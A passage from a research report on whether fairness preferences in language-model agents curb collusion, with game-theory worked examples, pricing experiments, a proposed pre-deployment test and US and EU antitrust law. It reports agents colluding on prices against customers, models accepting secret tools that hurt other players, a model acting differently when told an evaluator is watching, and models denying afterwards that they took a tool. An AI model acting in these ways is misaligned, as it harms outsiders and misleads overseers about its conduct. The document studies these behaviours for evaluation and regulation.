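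Some sellers proposed taking turns at making the most profitable sale, which divides the gains roughly equally over time. This is more direct evidence of an equal-split norm than a high price is, because the agents stated how they wanted to divide the sales. But a selfish seller could propose the same scheme, since the others would be unlikely to accept one that left them out.

The percentages are less reliable than the quoted messages. The scores depend on the judgement of o3, which was also one of the models tested. Some high scores went to a seller and a buyer who agreed on a price after the researchers had blocked messages between sellers. A private deal like this may shut out rivals, but it can also be ordinary bargaining. To tell which it was, an observer would need to know what the excluded traders lost.

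## Does an agent's fairness extend to those outside the bargain?

Two agents can treat each other fairly and still take money from a customer or supplier. Whether they do depends on whose payoffs they consider, which is separate from how much they dislike unequal payoffs. People who bargain in front of a powerless third person put equality with their partner first. Language models treat outsiders differently depending on the prompt and the wording of an offer.

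### Giving the outsider a weight

In the Cournot example with two buyers, a total quantity of X gives the buyers a joint gain of X(15 − X) and the sellers a surplus of X²/2. Suppose the buyers choose X jointly and give the sellers' surplus a weight of λ. They then maximise

X(15 − X) + λX²/2.

Buying slightly more changes this sum at a rate of 15 − 2X + λX. Setting the rate to zero gives

X = 15/(2 − λ).

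| Weight on sellers (λ) | Total quantity | Buyers' joint gain | Sellers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 28.125 | 84.375 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

At λ = 0 the buyers collude fully. At λ = 0.5 they buy the Nash quantity, so their concern for the sellers exactly cancels the collusion. At λ = 1 they buy the efficient quantity.

Fairness between the two buyers does not change these figures. Their payoffs differ by (x₁ − x₂)(15 − X), which is zero whenever they buy equal quantities, whatever the total X. Buyers who dislike payoff gaps or unequal shares would therefore divide X evenly, but neither preference would give them a reason to choose a different X.

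Including the sellers in the comparison does not necessarily help them either. Suppose one company receives all of the sellers' surplus. Under full collusion, the company and each of the two buyers gain 28.125. In the Nash outcome, the company gets 50 and each buyer gets 25. Buyers who wanted equal payoffs for all three would therefore prefer full collusion. A preference for equality depends only on how the sellers' payoff compares with the buyers', whereas the weight λ protects the sellers by giving weight to their losses.

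Two buyers with λ = 0.5 buy 15 in total if each chooses its own best quantity, but only 10 if they coordinate. The total is higher when they act separately because neither considers how its purchases raise the price for the other.

### People bargaining over a third person's share

A laboratory experiment shows how people trade off the two kinds of fairness. In *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021), 144 students in Vienna played in groups of three, and each group had 72 points to divide. Two members bargained over the division, and the third had no say. The bargainers could exchange as many offers as they liked for two minutes but could not send messages. If they failed to agree, all three got nothing. The students played 20 rounds with changing partners, and the main analysis covers the last 15.

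The two bargainers kept equal amounts in 90.5 per cent of agreements, but the third person's share varied much more. The third person received nothing in 35 per cent of agreements, an equal third in 24 per cent, and about 15 per cent of the points on average. Many bargainers gave the third person nothing when paired with one partner and a full third when paired with another.

This looks inconsistent, but fixed Fehr–Schmidt preferences can explain it. With three players, the formula averages the gaps between a player and each of the other two. Suppose both bargainers are level with each other and ahead of the third person. If one of them gives up a point alone, its utility changes by

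−1 + β − α/2.

The point costs 1, narrows the gap with the third person by 2 and puts the giver 1 behind its partner. Since β is below 1, the change is always negative, so nobody gives alone. If both give up a point, each one's utility changes by

−1 + 1.5β,

which is positive if β is above 2/3. A person may therefore be willing to give only if the partner gives as well.

When the two bargainers disagree, Schwaninger assumes that they choose the split that maximizes the product of their utilities, a standard rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. A bargainer with β = 0.45 would rather keep everything. With a partner whose β is 0.7, this bargainer gets their way and the third person receives nothing, but with a partner whose β is 0.9, they agree to an equal three-way split.

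This model accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in what third parties received. A share-based model accounted for 69 per cent, even though it could fit a wider range of behaviour. Like the experiment by Charness and Rabin, this result is evidence against the idea that people compare themselves with the group average, but it does not show whether they compare by gaps or by ratios.

The offers support the same conclusion. None of the 720 opening offers had the proposer giving up more than the partner to benefit the third person. Of the 890 later counteroffers that raised the third person's share, only 31 had the proposer giving up more than the partner.

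If language-model agents behaved similarly, testing one agent alone would not reveal how it treats outsiders, because an agent that gives generously in a dictator game could give nothing when its partner refuses to match it. The experiment also made the outsider hard to overlook, because every offer had to state that person's payoff. Fish and colleagues gave their pricing agents no figure for what customers lost.

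### Pricing agents trained to be "moral"

An experiment on pricing tests more directly whether changing an agent's preferences protects buyers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on new examples. Each version learned from 400 worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move. The solutions calculated the best strategy under one of two utilities:

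- **Rational:** the agent's own expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other player.
- **Moral:** (1 − κ) times that payoff, plus κ times what the agent would earn if the other player used the same strategy as the agent.

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed the moral utility, which is based on Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues set κ, the weight on this principle, to 0.5.

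In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rational agent that is sure the other player will defect also defects, since that earns 1 instead of 0. The moral agent cooperates even when it is sure of the same thing. It values cooperating at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because it would earn 3 if both cooperated, and defecting at only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

Lu and colleagues then had pairs of agents set prices in the market that Fish and colleagues used, with versions of the same profitability and undercutting prompts. They ran each combination three times, with 300 rounds per run, though one caption lists two runs for the mixed pair. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds. The figures for buyers' surplus, which Lu and colleagues do not report, come from applying the demand formula to those average prices.

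| Pair | Price, profit prompt | Buyers' surplus | Price, undercutting prompt | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified GPT-4o agents | $1.838 | 39 | $1.528 | 66 |
| Two rational agents | $1.726 | 49 | $1.475 | 71 |
| Two moral agents | $1.639 | 56 | $1.436 | 75 |
| One rational and one moral agent | $1.656 (rational), $1.683 (moral) | 54 | $1.483 (rational), $1.490 (moral) | 70 |

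For comparison, buyers' surplus is 71.5 at the Nash price of about $1.47 and 32.7 at the joint-profit price.

The moral pair was the best for buyers under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, it charged less than the Nash price. With the profit prompt, it charged about 17 cents more than the Nash price, so buyers were worse off than under ordinary competition. Switching prompts changed the moral pair's price by 20 cents, about as much as the difference between moral and unmodified agents under the profit prompt.

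Lu and colleagues consider the prices below the Nash level consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalised. But the moral utility counts only the firm's own profit, first against the rival's expected price and then against a rival that charges the same price, and leaves out buyers. If both firms must charge the same price, each earns most at the joint-profit price, so the Kantian term pushes prices up.

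The size of this effect follows from the demand formula. Let s be the fraction of potential customers who buy from each firm. When both firms have the moral utility, they have no reason to change a common price p if

4(p − 1)[1 − (1 + κ)s] = 1.

At κ = 0 this gives the Nash price of about $1.47, at κ = 0.5 about $1.71, and at κ = 1 the joint-profit price. A firm that followed the moral utility exactly would therefore charge more than a selfish firm in a single round. In the experiment, the moral agents charged less than $1.71 under both prompts and less than the rational agents when each type played against itself.

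The low prices must have come from something else. Both fine-tuned versions charged less than the original GPT-4o, so some of the reduction may be a side effect of training on step-by-step payoff calculations. The moral agents also tended to stay at a price once they reached it, so with so few runs, an early low price could have had a large effect on the averages. The training also didn't instil the intended utilities precisely. When Lu and colleagues estimated κ from the agents' choices in other games, they got 0.41 for the moral agent and 0.17 for the rational one, whose κ should have been zero.

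The original GPT-4o better illustrates the limits of fairness between players. When it moved second in the prisoner's dilemmas, it cooperated with a cooperative partner 98 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people, and its estimated guilt parameter was the highest of the three agents. It also set the highest prices under both prompts. The other player in this market is a rival firm, so a model that gives weight to the other player's interests may be slow to undercut that rival.

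To protect buyers, an objective would have to include their surplus, with a weight suited to the market. Suppose the two firms maximise their joint profit plus λ times buyers' surplus. At λ = 0.5, which was enough to cancel collusion between the two Cournot buyers, the firms would still charge about $1.77. They would return to the Nash price only at a λ of about 0.89. At the Nash price, about 94 per cent of potential customers already buy from one of the firms, so a small price rise loses few sales and mostly moves money from buyers to firms. An agent that values a dollar for buyers at 50 cents would still accept most of that transfer.

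### Accepting an advantage that harms other players

A company can choose what goes into an agent's objective, but other parties may tempt the agent later. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a tool that would help them and one partner at the expense of the other two players in a game. In the standard offer, they told the models that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. Models could refuse it without penalty.

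Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, accepted each of two such tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer.

A model can recognise that a tool is unfair and still accept it. Zeng and Rudzicz examined 40 explanations from GPT-4.1, which always accepted, and 40 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused. Both models frequently acknowledged that the tools were unfair, but GPT-4.1 gave the strategic benefit as its reason for accepting, while Claude refused on grounds of fairness. Like other stated reasons, these explanations do not establish what caused the choices.

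The refusals also depended on the offer's wording. Both models that had refused often accepted a neutral version, which kept the secrecy and exclusive access but removed adversarial language, including the statement that the tool was unfair. Four newer models, which received 50 offers of each kind, showed the same pattern.

| Model | Accepted when described as unfair (%, each tool) | Accepted when described neutrally (%, each tool) |
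|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 and 0 | 58 and 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | 100 and 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 and 28 | 100 and 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 and 68 | 100 and 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 and 0 | 100 and 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 100 |

The wording of an offer could also lead models to refuse it. When the offer itself raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0 and 16 per cent among the larger models in the main experiment, though three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half of the time.

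A preference over payoffs should not depend on whether someone calls a payoff unfair. But the models may have cared about the other players and failed to foresee the harm, because the neutral offer did not state that an exclusive advantage in a competitive game hurts the others. An offer in neutral language that stated how many points each player would gain or lose would show whether the models failed to foresee the harm or were indifferent to it.

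Some models may also have treated the offer as permission because it came from the game's designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this attribution, GPT-4.1's acceptance of one tool fell from 100 to 52 per cent, but most other models accepted as often as before. The instruction to maximise points also affected some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted one tool only 14 per cent of the time but still always accepted the other. All eight open-weight models behaved the same with or without the instruction.

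Refusing an unfair tool doesn't always show concern for the other players. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered tools that were openly available to everyone on equal terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them all. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them, which suggests that it distinguished fair offers from unfair ones, at least when the wording of the offer made the difference explicit.

The tools had large effects when four small models used them in play. In a bluffing card game, one tool roughly tripled the allies' scores, from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Zeng and Rudzicz also measured equality among all four players on a scale where 1 means equal scores. In a game about managing a shared resource, equality fell from 0.94 to 0.67 with one tool and to 0.79 with the other.

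These results make fairness look unreliable as a safeguard, because anyone who offers an agent such an advantage has no reason to call it unfair. Ordinary testing might miss the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of one unfair tool fell from 68 to 36 per cent when the prompt mentioned that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision. Asking the agents afterwards doesn't solve this either, because three of the four newer models in a follow-up sometimes denied having accepted a tool, almost always when the observer could see only the model's own report.

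### Punishing unfairness between others

An agent might also protect outsiders by acting against someone else's unfair bargain. Experimenters study this with third-party punishment, in which an observer can pay to penalise a player who treated another badly. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested five models and 54 people over 60 trials each. In every trial, one player divided $30 with another. The observer could accept the division and receive $10, or give up part of it to wipe out the divider's earnings. The other player kept the original share either way.

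People punished less when the division was more equal or punishment cost more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to this pattern but punished very unequal divisions even more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly all unequal divisions, whatever the cost. Llama 3 8B also punished often but was less sensitive to the size of the inequality. Qwen2.5 7B rarely punished.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models can enforce fairness norms at their own expense. The experiment does not show that they do so out of concern for the victim, who gains nothing from the punishment. The observer may simply envy the divider. Suppose the division is $27 to $3, and the observer has an envy parameter of α = 0.6 and no guilt. With three players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives:

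- accepting: 10 − 0.3 × 17 = 4.9;
- punishing at a cost of $2: 8;
- punishing at a cost of $6: 4.

The observer punishes when punishing costs $2 but not when it costs $6. It does not punish an even split of $15 each, because it values leaving the split alone at 7 and punishing at a cost of $2 at only 5.9. Envy alone therefore reproduces the human pattern of punishing less when the division is more equal or the cost is higher. An experimenter could remove envy by giving the observer $40, more than either player could have. If the observer still paid to punish, envy could not be the reason.

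The agents' prompts also gave them personalities, including levels of empathy, moral identity and social responsibility. This makes it harder to attribute the punishment to the models themselves, although the differences between models suggest that the personalities do not fully explain it.

Even if an agent punishes unfairness as an observer because it wants to enforce a norm, this is little evidence of how it would behave when it profits from the bargain. The observer in this experiment had no stake in the division and saw exactly what each player received. A seller that keeps its price high gains from the arrangement it would have to condemn, and it may not know what buyers lose. GPT-4o has been tested in both roles, though under different prompts. As an observer, it punished very unfair divisions more readily than people did, and as a seller, it charged the highest prices of the three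 agents Lu and colleagues compared.

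## What can developers and regulators change?

Developers can change an agent's instructions, its training and the information it receives. Companies and regulators can influence which models interact in a market and what contracts they can sign. Most of these changes strengthen or weaken harmful and harmless cooperation alike, because the agents' own payoffs can be identical in both.

### Five levers compared

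In the earlier Cournot game, two agents gain by cutting their total quantity from the Nash level of 10 to 7.5. This restraint harms nobody if the agents share a fishing ground, but it harms customers if the agents are sellers. Developers and regulators can distinguish the two cases only with measures that account for the effect on customers.

| Lever | Effect on harmless cooperation | Effect on collusion |
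|---|---|---|
| Prompt to maximise only the current payoff | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Prompt to count outsiders' losses too | None if there are no outsiders | Weakens it if the weight is large enough |
| Fine-tuning on the players' payoffs alone | Strengthens or weakens it | Same direction |
| Hiding rivals' moves | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Mixing different models | Can weaken it | Usually weakens it |
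| Enforceable contracts | Strengthen it | Strengthen it, unless courts refuse to enforce them |

Developers can separate the two cases with a prompt that gives enough weight to customers' surplus. At a weight of one half, colluding sellers would return to a total of 10, while agents on the fishing ground would stay at 7.5. But the right weight varies between markets, and sellers rarely observe their customers' surplus.

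Prompts can also have unintended effects. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Gemini agents choose quantities of two products for ten rounds. Agents told to outperform their competitor took five rounds to specialise partly in different products, while agents told to make efficient decisions divided the products completely within two rounds. Jain and Kiran do not report how often they repeated the test, and their prompts differed in stated goal as well as tone.

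Chen, Hansen and Lu report in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that telling GPT-4o to be selfish or to reason like a Kantian shifted its average behaviour only modestly, and its choices still hardly responded to payoffs. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred worked examples changed its estimated preferences much more. But neither the selfish nor the Kantian training objective counted anyone outside the game, so training on either one doesn't teach a model to distinguish cooperation in the fishing ground from collusion in the market. Developers could instead train on pairs of games in which the players' payoffs are identical but only one game in each pair harms an outsider.

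Restricting what agents see weakens both collusion and useful cooperation. Hiding past prices from one agent lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, but agents that saw only totals in Yao and colleagues' games struggled to cooperate. A shop can't easily hide its prices because it has to show them to customers, but a buyer running a tender can keep losing bids secret.

Messages between agents do not always raise prices, so blocking them may not be a useful precaution in every case. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, studied two sellers in a market with a Nash price of $6 and a joint-profit price of $8. The table gives each seller's median price. The last two columns show results when the prompt encouraged the agents to explore prices in search of more profit.

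| Model and prompt language | Neutral prompt, no messages | Exploring, no messages | Exploring, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | $6.80 and $6.20 | $7.30 and $7.30 | $6.79 and $6.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Portuguese | $7.10 and $7.00 | $8.30 and $8.30 | $4.95 and $5.44 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.49 and $7.36 | $7.01 and $8.90 | $7.02 and $7.21 |

Five of the six medians fell when the agents could talk, and two fell below the competitive price. Neves and Bussmann report representative runs, so chance could explain some of these differences.

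Regulators could encourage a mix of models to keep prices down, but like hiding information, this could also disrupt cooperation that people want. Differences between agents lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' market, while replacing one Gemini agent with a Qwen agent made groups miss their target in most of Huynh and colleagues' shared-pool games.

Contracts produced the most cooperation in *CoopEval*, but they would help sellers collude as much as they would help fishing boats cooperate. An agent that deviates from 3.75 units in the Cournot game gains about 3.5 for one round, so a contractual penalty of 4 would make deviating unprofitable, however impatient the agent is. Courts can enforce the boats' contract and refuse to enforce the sellers'. The sellers' contract would also be written evidence of an agreement, which is hard to prove when agents coordinate silently.

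### A test before deployment

A useful test would run the fishing and selling versions of the Cournot game side by side. The desirable result is about 7.5 in the fishing version and about 10 in the selling version, where there are customers. An agent that settles near 7.5 in both cooperates well when fishing but colludes when selling, while one that settles near 10 in both competes when selling but overuses the fishing ground.

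The games should be repeated, with an uncertain end. Selfish agents can sustain the lower quantities if the probability of another round is at least 0.53, so the evaluator could use probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. Choosing the lower quantities at 0.4 would suggest that the agents have a motive other than self-interest or failed to work out the incentives. A few games with an announced last round would help show whether cooperation depends on future payoffs.

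The evaluator should give one agent a higher cost than the other in half of the games, to see whether the agents aim for equal quantities, equal profits or a fixed proportion.

A separate ultimatum game should include the reduced-payoff test, in which refusing an 8:2 split leaves each side with a tenth of what the split offered it. The result matters for unequal markets, because an agent that cares about its share of the total may accept an arrangement that an agent averse to payoff gaps would abandon.

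Evaluators should record customers' surplus in every seller game and show the agents that figure in half of the games. If an agent understands the figure but still restricts output, ignorance of customers' loss cannot explain its behaviour.

Tests should present each condition in several neutral wordings, including the prompt that the company plans to use, and in any other languages the agent will use. Some games should also start with a record of earlier play, because a test that always starts afresh would miss how that history affects collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found that language-model agents with a more collusive history tended to return to collusion even after a rival had exploited them.

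The main part of such a test is affordable. Combining three versions of the game (fishing, selling, and selling with the customers' surplus shown), two probabilities of another round, two cost arrangements and five wordings gives 60 conditions. Running each condition 20 times takes 1,200 games. Neves and Bussmann paid about $0.18 for a 400-round simulation with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $1.51 with Sabiá-3. At those rates, 1,200 games of that length would cost about $200 to $1,800, though current reasoning models may cost much more.

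### Can laboratory games predict deployed behaviour?

Chen and colleagues propose making similar tests part of AI governance. An evaluator would have a model play standard economic games, estimate its preferences and compare them with people's. The developer could then train the model towards a chosen utility function, and the evaluator would check the result in other settings. Each certificate would cover one combination of model version, system prompt, tools, field of use and decision-making powers, and would lapse or require a new test if the model, prompt, tools or field changed. Evaluators would have controlled access to the model, so developers would not have to publish its code or weights.

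In the lighter version of the proposal, developers that disclose information about their training rewards, pass the tests and document them would be presumed not negligent if the model later caused harm. In the stricter version, high-impact systems would need insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand certification.

However, laboratory games may not predict what a deployed agent does. Chen and colleagues accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games used to estimate it. As evidence of transfer, they report that Kantian fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules) from 0.22 to 0.84, though it did not reduce hallucination. This shows that training on games can change other behaviour, but not that a model's score in the games predicts its later conduct, which a certificate depends on.

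Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o's guilt parameter at 0.67, nearly three times the human figure of 0.24, yet the model set higher prices than either fine-tuned version. A regulator who relied on guilt as a sign of safety would have chosen the model with the highest prices of the three. Repeated pricing games, which Chen and colleagues also recommend, are closer to the intended use. Even in these games, the moral agents charged more than the Nash price under the profit prompt, although Chen and colleagues describe them as resisting stable collusion.

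Companies could also cheat by adding a layer that recognises famous games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues propose varying the payoffs and stories, looking for "fair" play that ignores payoffs, and treating evasion like a carmaker's use of a defeat device in an emissions test. These precautions should catch a crude layer, but they might miss a model that responds to signs of a test by working out the fair answer for each set of payoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, accepted an unfair tool less often when its prompt mentioned an outside evaluator.

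### Agreement and parallel conduct in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff must show an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished agreements from parallel conduct, in which competitors independently make the same decision. Parallel conduct does not violate Section 1, even when each firm observes the others and adjusts to them. An agreement can be tacit, but what economists call tacit collusion often involves no agreement in the legal sense.

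Separately deployed pricing agents can therefore keep prices high without breaking this law. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without exchanging messages, and those prices would not prove an agreement. A written plan to avoid a price war would not prove one either, because it shows only that an agent expects its rival to react. A ban on such conduct would also be hard to obey, since a seller has to consider its rivals' prices to compete.

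Plaintiffs have a better chance when competitors share software. Two appeals cases concern pricing software from Rainmaker, a company Cendyn later bought. In *Gibson*, hotel guests complained that prices in Las Vegas had risen after competing hotels licensed the software. They did not allege that it used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

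In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a claim against Atlantic City casino hotels to proceed in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this complaint did allege that the hotels had an agreement and that the software drew on each hotel's non-public prices and occupancy. The hotels allegedly followed 90 per cent of the software's recommendations. They had the right to overrule it, but that did not defeat the claim, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026). The Las Vegas plaintiffs had also cited a 90 per cent acceptance rate, so the rate alone does not explain the different outcomes. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that claims can survive if competitors pooled confidential data through the software.

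The Third Circuit decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough for their case to continue. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, stressed this in September 2026. In a criminal case, the government must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. Glad advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information.

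### Concerted practices in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices". In a concerted practice, companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. They need not reach an agreement, but they must have some direct or indirect contact. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. European law, too, is therefore difficult to apply to agents that only watch each other's prices and respond.

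Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, a company cannot escape liability for an illegal practice by arguing that an algorithm set the price. The Commission treats the algorithm as being under the company's control, much like an employee. But someone still has to prove the illegal practice. The Commission's guidance from the third quarter of 2026 concerns a different problem from collusion, dominant companies that exclude rivals, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

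The contact needed for a concerted practice can take place through a shared platform. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of an online booking system sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts. The Court of Justice held that courts may presume that agencies which knew of the message took part in a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or offered other evidence that they did not take part. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. If only a company's language-model agent read a similar message, that would raise the question of whether the company knew of it.

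### What prompts and shared providers might change

Using the same model provider does not by itself create an agreement between sellers. In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit compared the pricing software to a market-research firm that several hotels hire independently. Two sellers that use the same general-purpose model with their own prompts are in a similar position. That changes if the provider uses one seller's confidential prices to advise the other. Training a model on such data is less clear-cut. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, discussing the Justice Department's settlements over RealPage's rental-pricing software, notes that courts and regulators may treat training differently from using the data to recommend a price.

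The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a company restrains trade by independently giving a third party binding control over its prices. That question will matter more if merchants let a vendor's agent change prices without human approval.

Existing law already covers competitors that agree to give their agents the same instructions. A harder case is a vendor that tells all its customers that their agents will avoid price wars. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the US agencies have argued that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that shows acceptance, can be enough to establish an agreement, and that signing up with a common provider can be such conduct. If one company writes the same instruction on its own, there is no obvious second party to an agreement. Messages between agents would leave better evidence, because a record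 of them would show the proposal and the reply.

California's law on shared pricing algorithms, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers algorithms that have at least two users and use competitor data, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Sellers whose agents come from one vendor and read each other's posted prices could arguably meet that definition. But a violation also requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may add little to existing prohibitions, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025). The law does make complaints easier to bring, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

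Federal guidance on collaboration between competitors is unsettled. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* (2026). The Justice Department asked for comments on whether algorithmic pricing needs guidance, and the agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July.

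### Is there a gap in the law?

The main reason to see a gap in the law is that buyers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, write that current law struggles with purely automated collusion. Jain and Kiran worry that companies will use innocent-sounding prompts and still end up dividing a market. They want companies to disclose their prompts and test several wordings before deployment, and regulators to explain when similar prompts create a risk of liability.

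Some advocates of tougher enforcement focus on shared software. The American Antitrust Institute, for example, urged the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider *Gibson* (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). A different result would have helped buyers where competitors license the same product, but would not have applied to agents that each company deploys separately.

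The International Center for Law & Economics has asked US agencies to require evidence that companies coordinated, not just that they used the same software. Under a looser rule, a company could face a lawsuit for choosing the same good product as its rivals.

Other researchers doubt that this kind of collusion would survive ordinary differences between companies. Luo and colleagues studied a game in which each company chooses a type of pretrained pricing policy and a rule for updating it. They looked for combinations of choices in which no company would gain by switching. When the companies had equal costs, language models and two older kinds of learning algorithm each had at least one such combination that led to collusion. When costs were unequal, collusion among Q-learning agents fell substantially, although earlier work had found that it persisted. Shorter interactions also reduced it.

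These results give less reason for alarm but do not show that market differences are enough to protect buyers. The finding on unequal costs concerns Q-learning, and Keppo and colleagues' unequal pairs of GPT-5 mini agents still charged well above the Nash price. Companies that buy the same agent from the same vendor may also differ less than the argument assumes.

Requiring companies to disclose their prompts could help regulators, but publishing the prompts could make coordination easier, because a seller that can read its rival's prompt can better predict how the rival's agent will respond. Companies could instead file their prompts confidentially with the regulator, which could then test the agents as companies use them.
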